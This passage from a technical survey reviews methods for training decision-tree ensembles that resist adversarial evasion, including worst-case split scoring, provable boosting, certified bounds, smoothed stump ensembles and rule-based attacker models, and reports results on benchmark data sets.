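| All ambiguous points right | (−4, 4) | (4, 8) | 2.49 |
| All ambiguous points left | (−4, 8) | (4, 4) | 2.49 |
| Swapped | (−2, 6) | (2, 6) | 0.57 |

The first split's robust score is 0.57. Suppose another feature offers a second split with sums of (−3, 6) and (3, 6). No points lie near its threshold, so its score is 1.29 with or without an attack. Robust training picks the second split because 1.29 is higher than 0.57, whereas ordinary training picks the first because it scores 5.14 without an attack.

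Checking only four cases can miss the worst one. The sums in the example could come from 48 points under the logistic loss, with every prediction at 50%. The two left-hand groups would then have three points of class 1 for each point of class 0, and the right-hand groups would have the reverse. An attacker who chooses a side for each ambiguous point can put all those of class 0 on the left and all those of class 1 on the right. The gradient sum is then zero on both sides, and so is the score. The method would still choose this split over a rival with a secure score of 0.32, although the rival's worst case is better.

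Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, measured how often the four cases miss a more damaging arrangement. They compared the four cases with a search that takes the ambiguous points one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. On four data sets, the search found a more damaging arrangement than the four cases did at 88% to 99.7% of the splits, while the four cases found the more damaging one at no more than 8.6%. An inflated score does harm only when it changes which split is chosen, and the comparison doesn't show how often that happens.

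Chen and colleagues released their code as an extra training option in XGBoost. The code applies one ε to all features, so they advise scaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1 first, though the method would also work with a separate limit for each feature. Missing values need care because it is unclear what a small change to one would be. A common file format leaves out zeros, and XGBoost reads these as missing, so users have to write the zeros back in.

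### Results on eleven data sets

Chen and colleagues trained ordinary and robust XGBoost models with equal numbers of trees on eleven data sets, with 546 to 10.5 million training points each. They attacked test inputs that the model classified correctly, generally 5,000 per data set but about 100 for the two smallest sets and for the set of handwritten 2s and 6s. Their black-box attack uses only the predicted labels. It picks a direction, finds by binary search how far an input must move before its label changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The table gives the average L∞ distance the attack found.

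| Data | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.072 | 0.373 | 5.18 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.049 | 0.156 | 3.18 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.168 | 0.406 | 2.42 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.060 | 0.139 | 2.32 |
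| Web spam | 0.05 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 2.04 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.215 | 0.411 | 1.91 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.05 | 0.760 | 0.709 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 1.57 |
| Motor faults (Sensorless) | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 1.52 |
| Forest cover (covtype) | 0.2 | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.061 | 0.081 | 1.31 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.2 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 1.16 |
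| Engine misfires (ijcnn1) | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.054 | 1.15 |

The average distance rose on every data set, by a factor of 1.15 to 5.18. Accuracy stayed the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, rose on the two smallest sets and fell on the other seven. It fell most on cod-rna, where the error rate rose from 3.5% to 12.0% while the average distance rose by 16%.

The three image sets did best, probably because most pixels in the digit images are close to black or white. A threshold near the middle of the range therefore has few ambiguous points, even with an ε of 0.3. When values are spread evenly over the range, every useful threshold has many points nearby, so the learner must give up either accuracy or distance.

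Some robust models needed deeper trees to reach an accuracy comparable to that of ordinary models. Chen and colleagues raised the maximum depth from 6 to 8 for breast cancer, from 4 to 5 for cod-rna and from 4 to 6 for the 2s and 6s. They also tested whether keeping ordinary trees shallow, and so simpler, makes them robust. On MNIST, ordinary models of every depth they tried were much easier to evade than the robust ones.

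More trees can recover some of the lost accuracy. On cod-rna, the robust model's accuracy rose from 0.810 with 20 trees to 0.925 with 200. Over the same range, its average distance fell from 0.077 to 0.058, so the model lost some robustness as it gained accuracy.

### How reliable the distances are

A black-box attack can overstate how far an input must move to change a model's prediction. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) attacked an ordinary MNIST model with 200 trees per digit and compared the results with the exact minimum distances. One black-box attack, SignOPT, found changes 13.93 times as large as necessary, and another found changes 8.36 times as large. The error may differ between the ordinary and the robust model, so the factor of 5.18 on MNIST is uncertain.

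Chen and colleagues had exact distances from the solver for five data sets. The gains on these ranged from 1.19 times on ijcnn1 to 4.92 times on the 2s and 6s, and all five were larger than the gains measured with the black-box attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues later retrained the models for four of these data sets and found gains of 1.2 to 5.1 times with the exact solver, which confirms that the method makes these models harder to evade.

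Robust training can increase the distance needed to evade a model and still leave it vulnerable to perturbations within the training ε. For the robust cod-rna model, the exact average distance was 0.054, about a quarter of its training ε of 0.2. The average exceeded the training ε on only four data sets (breast cancer and the three image sets), using exact distances where they exist and black-box ones elsewhere. Even on those four, individual inputs can have distances below ε.

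The training ε may have been too large for some data. When Chen, Wang and colleagues applied the method to random forests on cod-rna, the best accuracy on held-out data was 79.5% with an ε of 0.2 and 91% with an ε of 0.03. The forest trained with an ε of 0.03 had an exact average distance of 0.051, compared with 0.033 for an ordinary forest. Their boosted model, trained with an ε of 0.2, had an only slightly larger distance, 0.056, and a lower test accuracy, 88.1% compared with the forest's 92.6%. Forests and boosted models are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that training against a very strong attacker can reduce accuracy and add little robustness.

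### Other distances, single trees and forests

The robust models were also harder to evade under L1 and L2, although they were trained against L∞ changes. On the five data sets with exact distances, the average distance needed for evasion rose by a factor of 1.10 to 2.56 under L1 and 1.14 to 4.29 under L2. Both gains were largest on the 2s and 6s, where adversarial boosting had made the ensemble easier to evade under both measures.

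Chen and colleagues tested the information gain version on single trees with three small data sets. The exact L∞ distance rose from 0.173 to 0.463 on breast cancer, from 0.060 to 0.203 on diabetes and from 0.096 to 0.358 on ionosphere, a set of radar readings. Accuracy rose on two of the sets and fell from 0.747 to 0.688 on diabetes. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why a robust tree can be more accurate than an ordinary one. Its thresholds tend to lie where there are few points, so random noise in the data matters less, and the lower scores make the learner less likely to split. The test sets are too small to establish whether robust trees are more accurate, since the rise from 0.929 to 0.986 on ionosphere amounts to four inputs out of 70.

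For random forests, the exact distance also rose on three data sets, by a factor of 1.62 to 2.82, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### Gaps between the split score and the finished model

A good robust score does not guarantee anything about the finished ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that the approximation of the worst case has no guarantees, but even an exact score would be insufficient for several reasons.

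The robust score uses leaf values that have already adjusted to the attack, because the XGBoost score is based on the values that best fit the points on each side. But the attacker acts after training, when the leaf values can no longer change. Chen and colleagues modified only the split score, so their leaf values still come from the unaltered points. In the worked example, these values are 0.86 on the left and −0.86 on the right. If the ambiguous points swap sides while these values stay in place, the objective is 1.71 higher than it would be without the split, even though the robust score of 0.57 indicates an improvement.

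The learner also stops accounting for an attacker's ability to move points across a split once it has made that split. Suppose the root of a tree splits at 0.50, ε is 0.1, and a malicious training point has a value of 0.55. The learner allows for the point's possible move when it scores the root, but then sends the point only to the right. If all the points on the left are benign, that side becomes a leaf that predicts "benign", and the attacker can reach it by lowering the value from 0.55 to 0.50. To prevent this, the learner would have to count the point on both branches as it grows the rest of the tree. Vos and Verwer's later method partly addresses the problem by moving some of these points to the side an attacker would choose.

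Their method also tries more thresholds than that of Chen and colleagues, who consider only those halfway between neighbouring values. These are not always the safest. Suppose fifty points of one class have a value of 0.35, a single point of the other class has a value of 0.70, and ε is 0.2. An attacker can move all 51 points across the halfway threshold of 0.525, but only the single point across a threshold of 0.56.

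In boosting, the attack also affects the earlier trees, but the learner computes g and h from the current ensemble's predictions for the unaltered points. Suppose the ensemble outputs 2 for a class 1 point, and a small change to the point would lower that to −1. Under the logistic loss, g is −0.12 for the original point and −0.73 for the altered one. The next tree therefore gives the point about a sixth of the weight it would have under attack, and may do little to protect it.

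Calzavara and colleagues criticize the method because, even for a single tree, the learner considers splits one at a time while the attacker can plan against all of them together. In their own tests, the method's models were easier to evade than those from adversarial boosting.

Users of the method therefore have to measure the robustness of the finished model separately. The exact solver is too slow for many ensembles. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), by several of the same researchers, presents a faster check that merges overlapping leaves from groups of trees to calculate a distance within which no evasion exists. This lower bound gets closer to the exact minimal distance as the groups grow, and equals it once a single group contains all the trees.

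## Boosting with provable robustness, 2019 to 2022

Choosing splits for the worst case makes trees harder to evade but doesn't bound how often an attacker can evade the finished ensemble. In a December 2019 NeurIPS paper, Andriushchenko and Hein train on the loss of the whole ensemble under attack. They calculate this loss exactly for stumps. For deeper trees, the exact calculation is NP-hard, so they minimize an upper bound on the loss. The same calculation on test inputs gives a certified bound on the robust test error.

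### The exact worst case for stumps

A stump on feature j with threshold b contributes

f(x) = w_l + w_r·[x_j ≥ b]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left leaf therefore has the value w_l and the right leaf w_l + w_r. Let F(x) be the sum of T such stumps and y the true class, 1 or −1. The attacker wants to push the margin, y·F(x), down to zero or below.

An L∞ attacker may change each feature by up to ε, whatever happens to the other features. Each stump reads only one feature, so the attacker's problem splits into one small problem per feature:

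lowest y·F(x) = Σ_k (lowest total, times y, of the stumps on feature k)

The stumps on one feature add up to a step function, and the attacker can reach only the steps between x_k − ε and x_k + ε. The method sorts the thresholds in this range and goes through them once, updating the total at each. This takes on the order of T log T operations per input. The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues that evasion is NP-complete does not cover stumps, because the trees in that proof test three features each.

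Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, ε is 0.2 and the true class is positive. One stump gives +2 at or above 0.4 and −1 below. Another gives +2 below 0.6 and −1 at or above. The attacker can reach every value from 0.3 to 0.7, which covers three steps:

| New value | First stump | Second stump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | +2 | −1 | 1 |

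The worst total is 1, so no attack within ε succeeds. On cod-rna, which has 271,617 test inputs, this calculation gave the exact robust test error of a 16-stump ensemble in 0.07 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took six and a half minutes.

### Fitting a new stump

The training loss is exponential, exp(−y·F(x)). It rises as the margin falls, so the attacker's highest loss occurs at the lowest margin, which the method already knows how to compute. To add a stump, it keeps the existing ones fixed and proceeds as follows:

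1. It picks a feature j and a threshold b.
2. For each training point, it adds up the worst totals for all features other than j. The new stump cannot affect them.
3. For feature j, it finds the worst total of the existing stumps that the attacker can reach on the left of b, and the worst on the right.
4. The point's lowest margin is the lower of two sums: the left total plus y·w_l, or the right total plus y·(w_l + w_r), if both sides are within reach.
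5. It chooses w_l and w_r to minimize the sum of the resulting losses, and repeats the process for other thresholds and features.

Step 5 is a convex problem, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. For a fixed altered input, the margin is linear in w_l and w_r, and the loss is convex. The loss stays convex after taking the maximum over altered inputs and summing over the training points. The method adjusts the two leaf values in turn until they converge.

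The method considers thresholds just beyond the attacker's reach from each training point, at x_ij − ε and x_ij + ε. These include safe positions that the halfway rule of Chen and colleagues misses. If several neighbouring thresholds give the same robust loss, the method chooses the middle of the range.

Each new stump is the best possible addition to the existing ones, but the resulting ensemble may not be the best possible. With n training points, each feature has up to 2n thresholds, and checking each threshold requires a pass over all the points, so the running time grows with n². PRAdaBoost, a boosting method from 2022, was designed to reduce this time.

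### A bound for trees

A deeper tree tests several features, so the worst case no longer splits by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein let the attacker choose the worst reachable leaf in every tree separately:

lowest y·Σ_t f_t(x) ≥ Σ_t lowest y·f_t(x)

The left side is the true worst margin, where all trees receive the same altered input. The right side allows a different altered input for each tree, so it is never higher than the left. If the right side is above zero, the input is provably robust. Otherwise, the input counts as an error in the certified bound. The calculation visits the reachable leaves of each tree once.

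The two stumps in the earlier example show how loose the bound can be. Each has a worst value of −1, so the bound is −2 and the input fails the check, although its true worst total is 1. To get −1 from both stumps, the attacker would need a value that is both below 0.4 and above 0.6. If the stumps tested different features, the attacker could reach both leaves, and the bound of −2 would be exact.

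### Fitting and pruning a tree

For each training point, the method stores the summed bound for the earlier trees. It then grows the new tree greedily, one split at a time. At each node, it considers every point that the attacker could move there, so a point near a threshold is counted on both branches.

To fit a split, the method assumes that the attacker moves after the leaf values are fixed. The attacker then sends every ambiguous point of class 1 to the leaf with the lower value and every ambiguous point of class −1 to the leaf with the higher value. The method solves for the leaf values twice, once with the right leaf higher and once with the left leaf higher, and keeps the better solution. Chen and colleagues needed their four-case approximation because their score readjusts the leaf values to every arrangement of the points, which makes the worst arrangement much harder to find.

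Suppose the first tree's root splits at 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Four points of class −1 are on the left and four of class 1 are on the right, all too far from the threshold for the attack to move them across. One more point of each class is on the same side as the rest of its class, but close enough to be moved across. After the attack, each leaf has four points of one class and one of the other, and the best leaf values are −0.69 and 0.69. The robust loss is 8.0, compared with 10.0 without the tree. Fitting to the unaltered points would give leaf values of −1 and 1, the limits that Andriushchenko and Hein set because a pure leaf would otherwise get an infinite value. The loss under attack would then be 8.4.

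This procedure closes three gaps in the method of Chen and colleagues. It accounts for the attack when setting leaf values, still counts points that an attack can move across an earlier split, and weights each point to reflect attacks on the earlier trees.

A greedy split can still raise the bound for the tree as a whole. It may help points whose worst leaf is in another branch, which does not lower their bound, and harm other points. After growing a tree, the method therefore prunes it from the leaves upward until the bound on the training loss is lower than before the tree was added. In the extreme case, only the root split remains, which cannot raise the bound because setting both leaves to zero would leave it unchanged.

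Every new tree therefore lowers the upper limit on the robust training loss. The guarantee also holds if the learner adds only a fraction α of each tree, a common way to prevent overfitting. Because the loss is convex in the leaf values,

bound after adding α·f ≤ α·(bound after adding f) + (1 − α)·(bound before)

The guarantee applies to the training data, and robust test error can still rise. Andriushchenko and Hein chose the number of trees using held-out data.

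### Results against worst-case splits

The table compares boosted trees of depth 4. "Worst-case splits" is the method of Chen and colleagues, and "provable" is the method of Andriushchenko and Hein. An exact solver computed the robust test errors. All figures except ε are percentages.

| Data | ε | Test error, ordinary | Test error, worst-case splits | Test error, provable | Robust test error, ordinary | Robust test error, worst-case splits | Robust test error, provable |
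|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 | 22.1 | 27.3 | 55.2 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 41.6 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 90.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
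| Signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Signs for speed limits 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 20.9 |

Provable boosting had the lowest robust test error on all eight data sets. Some of the differences amount to only a few test inputs, such as the drop from 13.1% to 6.6% on breast cancer, which is nine inputs out of 137. The consistency across data sets is therefore stronger evidence than the result on any one of them.

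Choosing every split for its worst case can produce an ensemble that is easier to evade than one trained ordinarily. On the signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks, trees with worst-case splits had a robust test error of 9.7%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary training. Higher ordinary test error accounts for only 0.6 of the 3.7 percentage points. Stumps also did worse with worst-case splits, at 11.8% compared with 9.9%.

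Compared with ordinary training, provable boosting raised the test error on six data sets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on one. The largest increase was on diabetes, from 22.7% to 27.3%. The increases would have been larger with the perturbation sizes that Chen and colleagues used. Andriushchenko and Hein reduced ε from 0.2 to 0.05 on diabetes and from 0.2 to 0.025 on cod-rna to keep the accuracy of robust models close to that of ordinary ones. When they varied ε on three data sets, test error generally rose with it. A range of small values slightly improved accuracy, but only on sandals and sneakers.

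Trees of depth 4 were more robust than trees of depth 2 on every data set, but depth 8 helped on only some of them. On the signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks, depth 8 more than doubled the robust test error, from 4.7% to 10.6%.

The certified bound was at most half a percentage point above the exact value for the provable trees in the table, but as much as ten points above it for ordinary trees. This is probably because training lowers the bound itself, which favours trees whose bound is close to the exact value. With stumps, training on the summed bound took about a quarter as long as training on the exact loss and gave similar robustness on most data sets. The exact loss did clearly better on the signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks, with a robust test error of 6.7% compared with 8.9%.

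### Comparison with certified neural networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained one ensemble per class on all ten MNIST digits, with trees up to 30 levels deep and extra copies of the images shifted by one pixel. At ε = 0.3, the test error was 2.7% and the exact robust test error was 12.5%. The fast bound was looser here, at 15.8%, but took 4.6 seconds to compute for the whole test set, while the solver took five and a half days. A model by Chen and colleagues had a robust test error of 31.2%, but its trees were only 8 levels deep, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

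By then, researchers had also trained neural networks with certified bounds. The best one on MNIST, by Gowal and colleagues, had a test error of 1.7% and a certified bound of 8.1%, so it was more accurate and more robust than the trees. A network by Xiao and colleagues had the same test error as the trees and a weaker bound of 19.3%. However, attacks had succeeded on only 8.0% of its test inputs, so its robust test error could be lower or higher than the trees' 12.5%.

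On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the trees had a test error of 58.5% and a robust test error of 74.7% at ε = 8/255. The network by Gowal and colleagues had a test error of 50.5% and an upper bound of 68.0% on its robust test error. Trees that split on single pixels are a poor choice for photographs, but certified networks were not far ahead of them in 2019.

The networks have improved since, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the leading methods with careful tuning and got certified bounds of 6.1% on MNIST and 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation sizes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared such methods over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and robustness and found less recent progress than earlier papers had claimed,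 especially for large perturbations.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that exact verification is generally possible for trees but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. When Mao and colleagues tried to certify networks trained only on adversarial examples, they could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. However, an exact solver computed the robust test error of boosted trees trained on adversarial examples.

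### Why other distances are harder

The method for stumps depends on the attacker having a separate limit for each feature. Under L1 or L2, all features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the others. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how this affects the difficulty of checking robustness exactly.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1, L2 and other distances in between |
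|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Ensemble of stumps | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under L0, the attacker may change K features by any amount. The check finds the largest drop in the margin that changing each feature can cause, then adds up the K largest drops. Wang and colleagues applied this check to ensembles of 20 stumps that they had trained with the L∞ method of Andriushchenko and Hein, which protects against small changes to every feature. Changing a single feature by a large amount was still enough to defeat the model on 100% of the test inputs for diabetes, 95.6% for breast cancer and 26.4% for the 2s and 6s.

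The proof for L1 and L2 starts from knapsack, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some selection of items stays within a weight limit and reaches a target total value. It gives each item its own feature and stump. Under L1, the distance from the input to the stump's threshold equals the item's weight, and crossing the threshold lowers the ensemble's output by the item's value. The attacker's budget equals the weight limit, and the output starts at the target value, so an attack can bring the output down to zero only if a suitable selection of items exists. Under L2, the distance is the square root of the weight, because squared changes add up.

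Starting with the threshold that lowers the output most per unit of L1 budget does not always give the strongest attack. Suppose an ensemble's output is 0.9 and the budget is 1.0. Crossing threshold A uses 0.6 of the budget and lowers the output by 0.7. Crossing B or C uses 0.5 and lowers it by 0.5. An attacker who crosses A first has only 0.4 left, which is too little to cross B or C, so the output stops at 0.2. Crossing B and C instead brings it to −0.1.

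### An approximate check and the training built on it

Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and go through the features one by one. For each amount spent, they record the lowest output that changes to the features so far could produce. To include the next feature, they try every way to divide the budget between it and the earlier ones, rounding both parts up. With steps of 0.1, an attack that spends 0.45 on one feature and 0.55 on the rest is treated as spending 0.5 and 0.6. The rounding gives the attacker slightly more than the real budget, so the result is a valid bound.

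On five stump ensembles, the bound on L1 robust test error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value, and the check was 40 to 120 times as fast as the solver. For deeper trees, Wang and colleagues adapted the check that merges overlapping leaves from groups of trees, and its results were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values.

They train stumps with Andriushchenko and Hein's scheme, but replace the exact worst case with this approximate check. Choosing the two leaf values remains a convex problem. They found that ε has to start small and increase gradually during training. If training starts with the full ε, the first few stumps allow the attacker too much leeway, and later stumps can't easily make use of the shared budget.

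For a single tree, the method tracks how much of the budget each point has left at a node. Under L2, the remaining budget is

√(ε² − Σ (x_j − b)²)

where the sum runs over the splits that the attacker had to cross to get there. With an ε of 0.5, crossing a threshold at a distance of 0.3 leaves 0.4. For earlier trees in an ensemble, the method adds up each tree's own worst case, which lets the attacker spend the same budget again in every tree. Under L∞, the sum is loose only when trees test the same features. Under L1 and L2, it can be loose even when they test different ones.

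L1 training helped most when the L1 attacker could make changes that the L∞ attacker could not. On the 2s and 6s with an L1 budget of 1.0, the exact robust test error of stump ensembles was 99.5% after ordinary training, 44.2% after L∞ training with an ε of 0.3, and 33.5% after L1 training. With an L1 budget of 0.3, the error was 9.6% after L∞ training and 8.2% after L1 training. A change with an L1 size of 0.3 cannot move any feature by more than 0.3, so the L∞ training covered all of these attacks.

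Accuracy often fell sharply. On the 2s and 6s with the larger budget, test error rose from 2.8% to 7.7%. For ensembles of five trees on sandals and sneakers, L1 training lowered the robust test error from 99.9% to 65.2% but quadrupled the test error to 18.7%. Stumps did better on the same data and budget, with a robust test error of 32.2% and a test error of 12.4%. Under L∞, deeper trees had been more robust than stumps. The looser bound for trees may explain the reversal, although Wang and colleagues also trained the trees on fewer images to save time.

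The L2 results were even weaker. On the 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.8, the error under attack was 77.0% for L2-trained stumps and 93.6% for L2-trained trees. Always predicting the more common class would do better, so neither model would be useful against such an attacker.

### Smoothed stump ensembles

Randomized smoothing, a method from research on neural networks, avoids the search for a worst case. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so an answer with a large majority cannot change. If a share p of the copies gets the right class and p is above one half, the answer is safe against any change up to a radius of

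- σ·Φ⁻¹(p) under L2, for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution
- 2λ·(p − ½) under L1, for noise spread evenly between −λ and λ.

With neural networks, researchers have to estimate p, typically from 100,000 noisy copies per input, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, showed that for stumps one can calculate p exactly:

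1. They group the stumps by feature, which gives one step function per feature.
2. For each step, they calculate the probability that the noisy value falls there.
3. They combine the features one at a time. The noise on each feature is independent, so the probability of two outputs occurring together is the product of their probabilities.
4. They add up the probabilities of all totals that give the right class.

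The number of possible totals could grow exponentially, so Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid of 100 levels when they build the model. The calculation is exact for the rounded model.

Suppose three stumps test three different features and vote for class 1 when their feature is above its threshold. The input lies 0.32 above each threshold, and σ is 0.25. Each stump then votes for class 1 with probability 0.90. The probability that at least two do so is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, which gives a safe L2 radius of 0.48. Without smoothing, an attacker could change the answer by moving the input about 0.45, across two of the thresholds. Smoothing changes both the model and how it is checked, and the guarantee covers only the smoothed model.

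Training also uses the noise, counting each training point partly on the left of a threshold and partly on the right, in proportion to the probability that its noisy value falls there. With a σ of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.50, a point at 0.55 counts as 0.42 of a point on the left and 0.58 on the right. The learner picks the threshold with the lowest entropy under these weights and sets each leaf value to the weighted share of class 1. The basic version trains one stump per feature independently and drops those that separate the classes poorly.

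This version targets the typical output under noise, but a guarantee at a given radius requires more than a bare majority, so Horváth and colleagues added two boosting schemes. One fits each new stump to the gap between the true label and the output at the percentile the guarantee depends on. The other trains 20 stump ensembles in sequence, each time giving more weight to the points that the previous ensemble did not provably classify correctly, and combines the ensembles by vote.

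The next table compares the boosted smoothed ensembles with the stumps of Wang and colleagues. All figures except the budget are percentages. The L1 errors under attack for Wang and colleagues' stumps are exact, and all those for the smoothed ensembles are certified bounds.

| Data | Distance and budget | Test error, Wang and colleagues | Test error, smoothed | Error under attack, Wang and colleagues | Error under attack, smoothed |
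|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 16.1 |
| Diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 27.3 | 22.1 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| Sandals and sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 12.4 | 12.8 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | L1, 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, 1.0 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 33.5 | 5.9 |
| Breast cancer | L2, 0.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Sandals and sneakers | L2, 0.4 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 49.6 | 15.5 |
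| Handwritten 1s and 5s | L2, 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 3.7 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | L2, 0.8 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 77.0 | 10.4 |

The smoothed ensembles had lower errors under attack in every row and lower test errors in all but one. On the 2s and 6s under L2, they were provably correct on 89.6% of the test inputs, compared with 23.0% for the earlier method. Independent training without boosting gave the same 89.6%. The earlier models' L1 errors are exact, so the L1 gains must come from the smoothed models being harder to evade rather than from a tighter check.

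A useful baseline for the breast cancer rows is a model that always gives the same answer. In a separate test, Horváth and colleagues found that stumps trained without noise but evaluated under noise were correct on only 25.5% of the inputs at every radius from 0.25 to 0.75. This suggests that the model assigned nearly all inputs to the rarer class. If so, a model that always predicted the more common class would have an error of about 25.5% under any attack. Both of Wang and colleagues' breast cancer models did worse than that, and the boosted smoothed ensembles did moderately better.

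Exact calculation also gave larger guarantees than sampling. On the 1s and 5s, the average radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 noisy copies per input, and each input took less than a thousandth of a second. With very strong noise, the learner placed thresholds outside the range of the data. One such ensemble was provably correct on 87.3% of the 1s and 5s against an L1 change of 4.0.

Data on customers or patients often include categorical features, such as occupation, where adding noise makes little sense. Horváth and colleagues leave these features without noise and calculate how far a change to each could shift the ensemble's output. If the attacker may change k categorical features, they add up the k largest shifts and then apply the smoothing guarantee to the numerical features.

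They tested this on census and credit records, using balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes. A constant answer scores 50% on this measure. The census model scored 77.5% without an attack and was provably correct on 68.1% when the numerical features could change by an L2 distance of half a standard deviation. When the attacker could also change one category, the figure fell to 53.9%. The credit model fell from 74.1% to 52.7% when only one category could change. The method can therefore certify mixed data, but these two models lose most of their advantage over a constant answer once an attacker can change one category.

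This form of smoothing works for ensembles of stumps, and Horváth and colleagues describe an extension to single deeper trees. It does not cover ensembles of deeper trees, because the outputs of trees that share features are not independent under noise.

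## Training against attackers with rules, budgets and feature costs, 2018 to 2021

Most of the methods described so far apply the same limit, ε, to the attacker's changes to every feature, in both directions. In security data, the limits vary by feature and direction. A malware author can easily remove Microsoft's signature from a program but can hardly obtain one. A spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new hosting server. According to *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* (2021), uniform changes do not produce realistic attacks in malware detection, finance or social networks.

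If ε is too small for a feature that is easy to change, the model remains easy to evade. If ε is too large for a feature that is hard to change, the learner gives up accuracy to guard against changes that no attacker can make. Chen, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four points and two features. Training against equal changes in all directions produces a split that is 75% accurate and should stay so under attack. But the real attacker can raise the first feature further than ε allows, so one more point crosses the split and accuracy falls to 50%. A learner that uses the real limits finds a split that is 100% accurate with and without an attack.

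### Attack rules and budgets

Calzavara and colleagues posted their tree learner, TREANT, in 2019 and published the final version in 2020. They describe an attacker by a budget and a list of rules. Each rule specifies

- the feature it changes
- the range in which the feature's value must lie before the change
- the smallest and largest amounts the attacker may add, which can be negative
- the cost of using the rule once.

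The attacker may apply rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. A rule can limit changes to one direction, and a feature without a rule cannot change. The lies about working hours and capital gains in the earlier census experiment follow the same scheme.

Suppose a rule lets the attacker add up to 3 to a feature, at a cost of 1, while the feature's value is between 6 and 10. The input has the value 9, the tree's threshold is 12, and the budget is 2. An attacker who adds 3 first reaches 12, which does not cross the threshold, and cannot use the rule again because 12 is outside the range. Adding 1 and then 3 gives 13, which crosses the threshold. The strongest attack may therefore include a small step that does not cross a threshold by itself.

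Rules can also express some of the usual distances. For an L0 attack, every feature gets a rule that allows any change at a cost of 1, and the budget is the number of features the attacker may change. For L1, each rule allows a small step at a cost equal to the step's size. L∞ would need a separate budget for each feature, which Calzavara and colleagues did not implement.

### Fitting the leaves to the attack

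TREANT minimizes the loss under attack, which is the highest loss the attacker can cause on each training point, summed over all the points. For a candidate split, it sorts the points into three sets. A point belongs to the left set if every version of it that the attacker can produce within the budget stays at or below the threshold, and to the right set if every such version stays above it. The remaining points, which the attacker can send to either side, form the undecided set.

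The four-case method of 2019 tries a few arrangements of the undecided points and finds the best leaf values for each. TREANT finds the leaf values and the attacker's response together. If w_l and w_r are the values of the left and right leaves and ℓ is the loss for one point, it minimizes

Σ_left ℓ(w_l, y) + Σ_right ℓ(w_r, y) + Σ_undecided max(ℓ(w_l, y), ℓ(w_r, y))

The maximum covers every arrangement because the attacker sends each undecided point to the leaf that gives it the higher loss. If ℓ is convex, the whole expression is too, and a numerical solver can find the best pair of leaf values. Andriushchenko and Hein fit leaves on the same principle.

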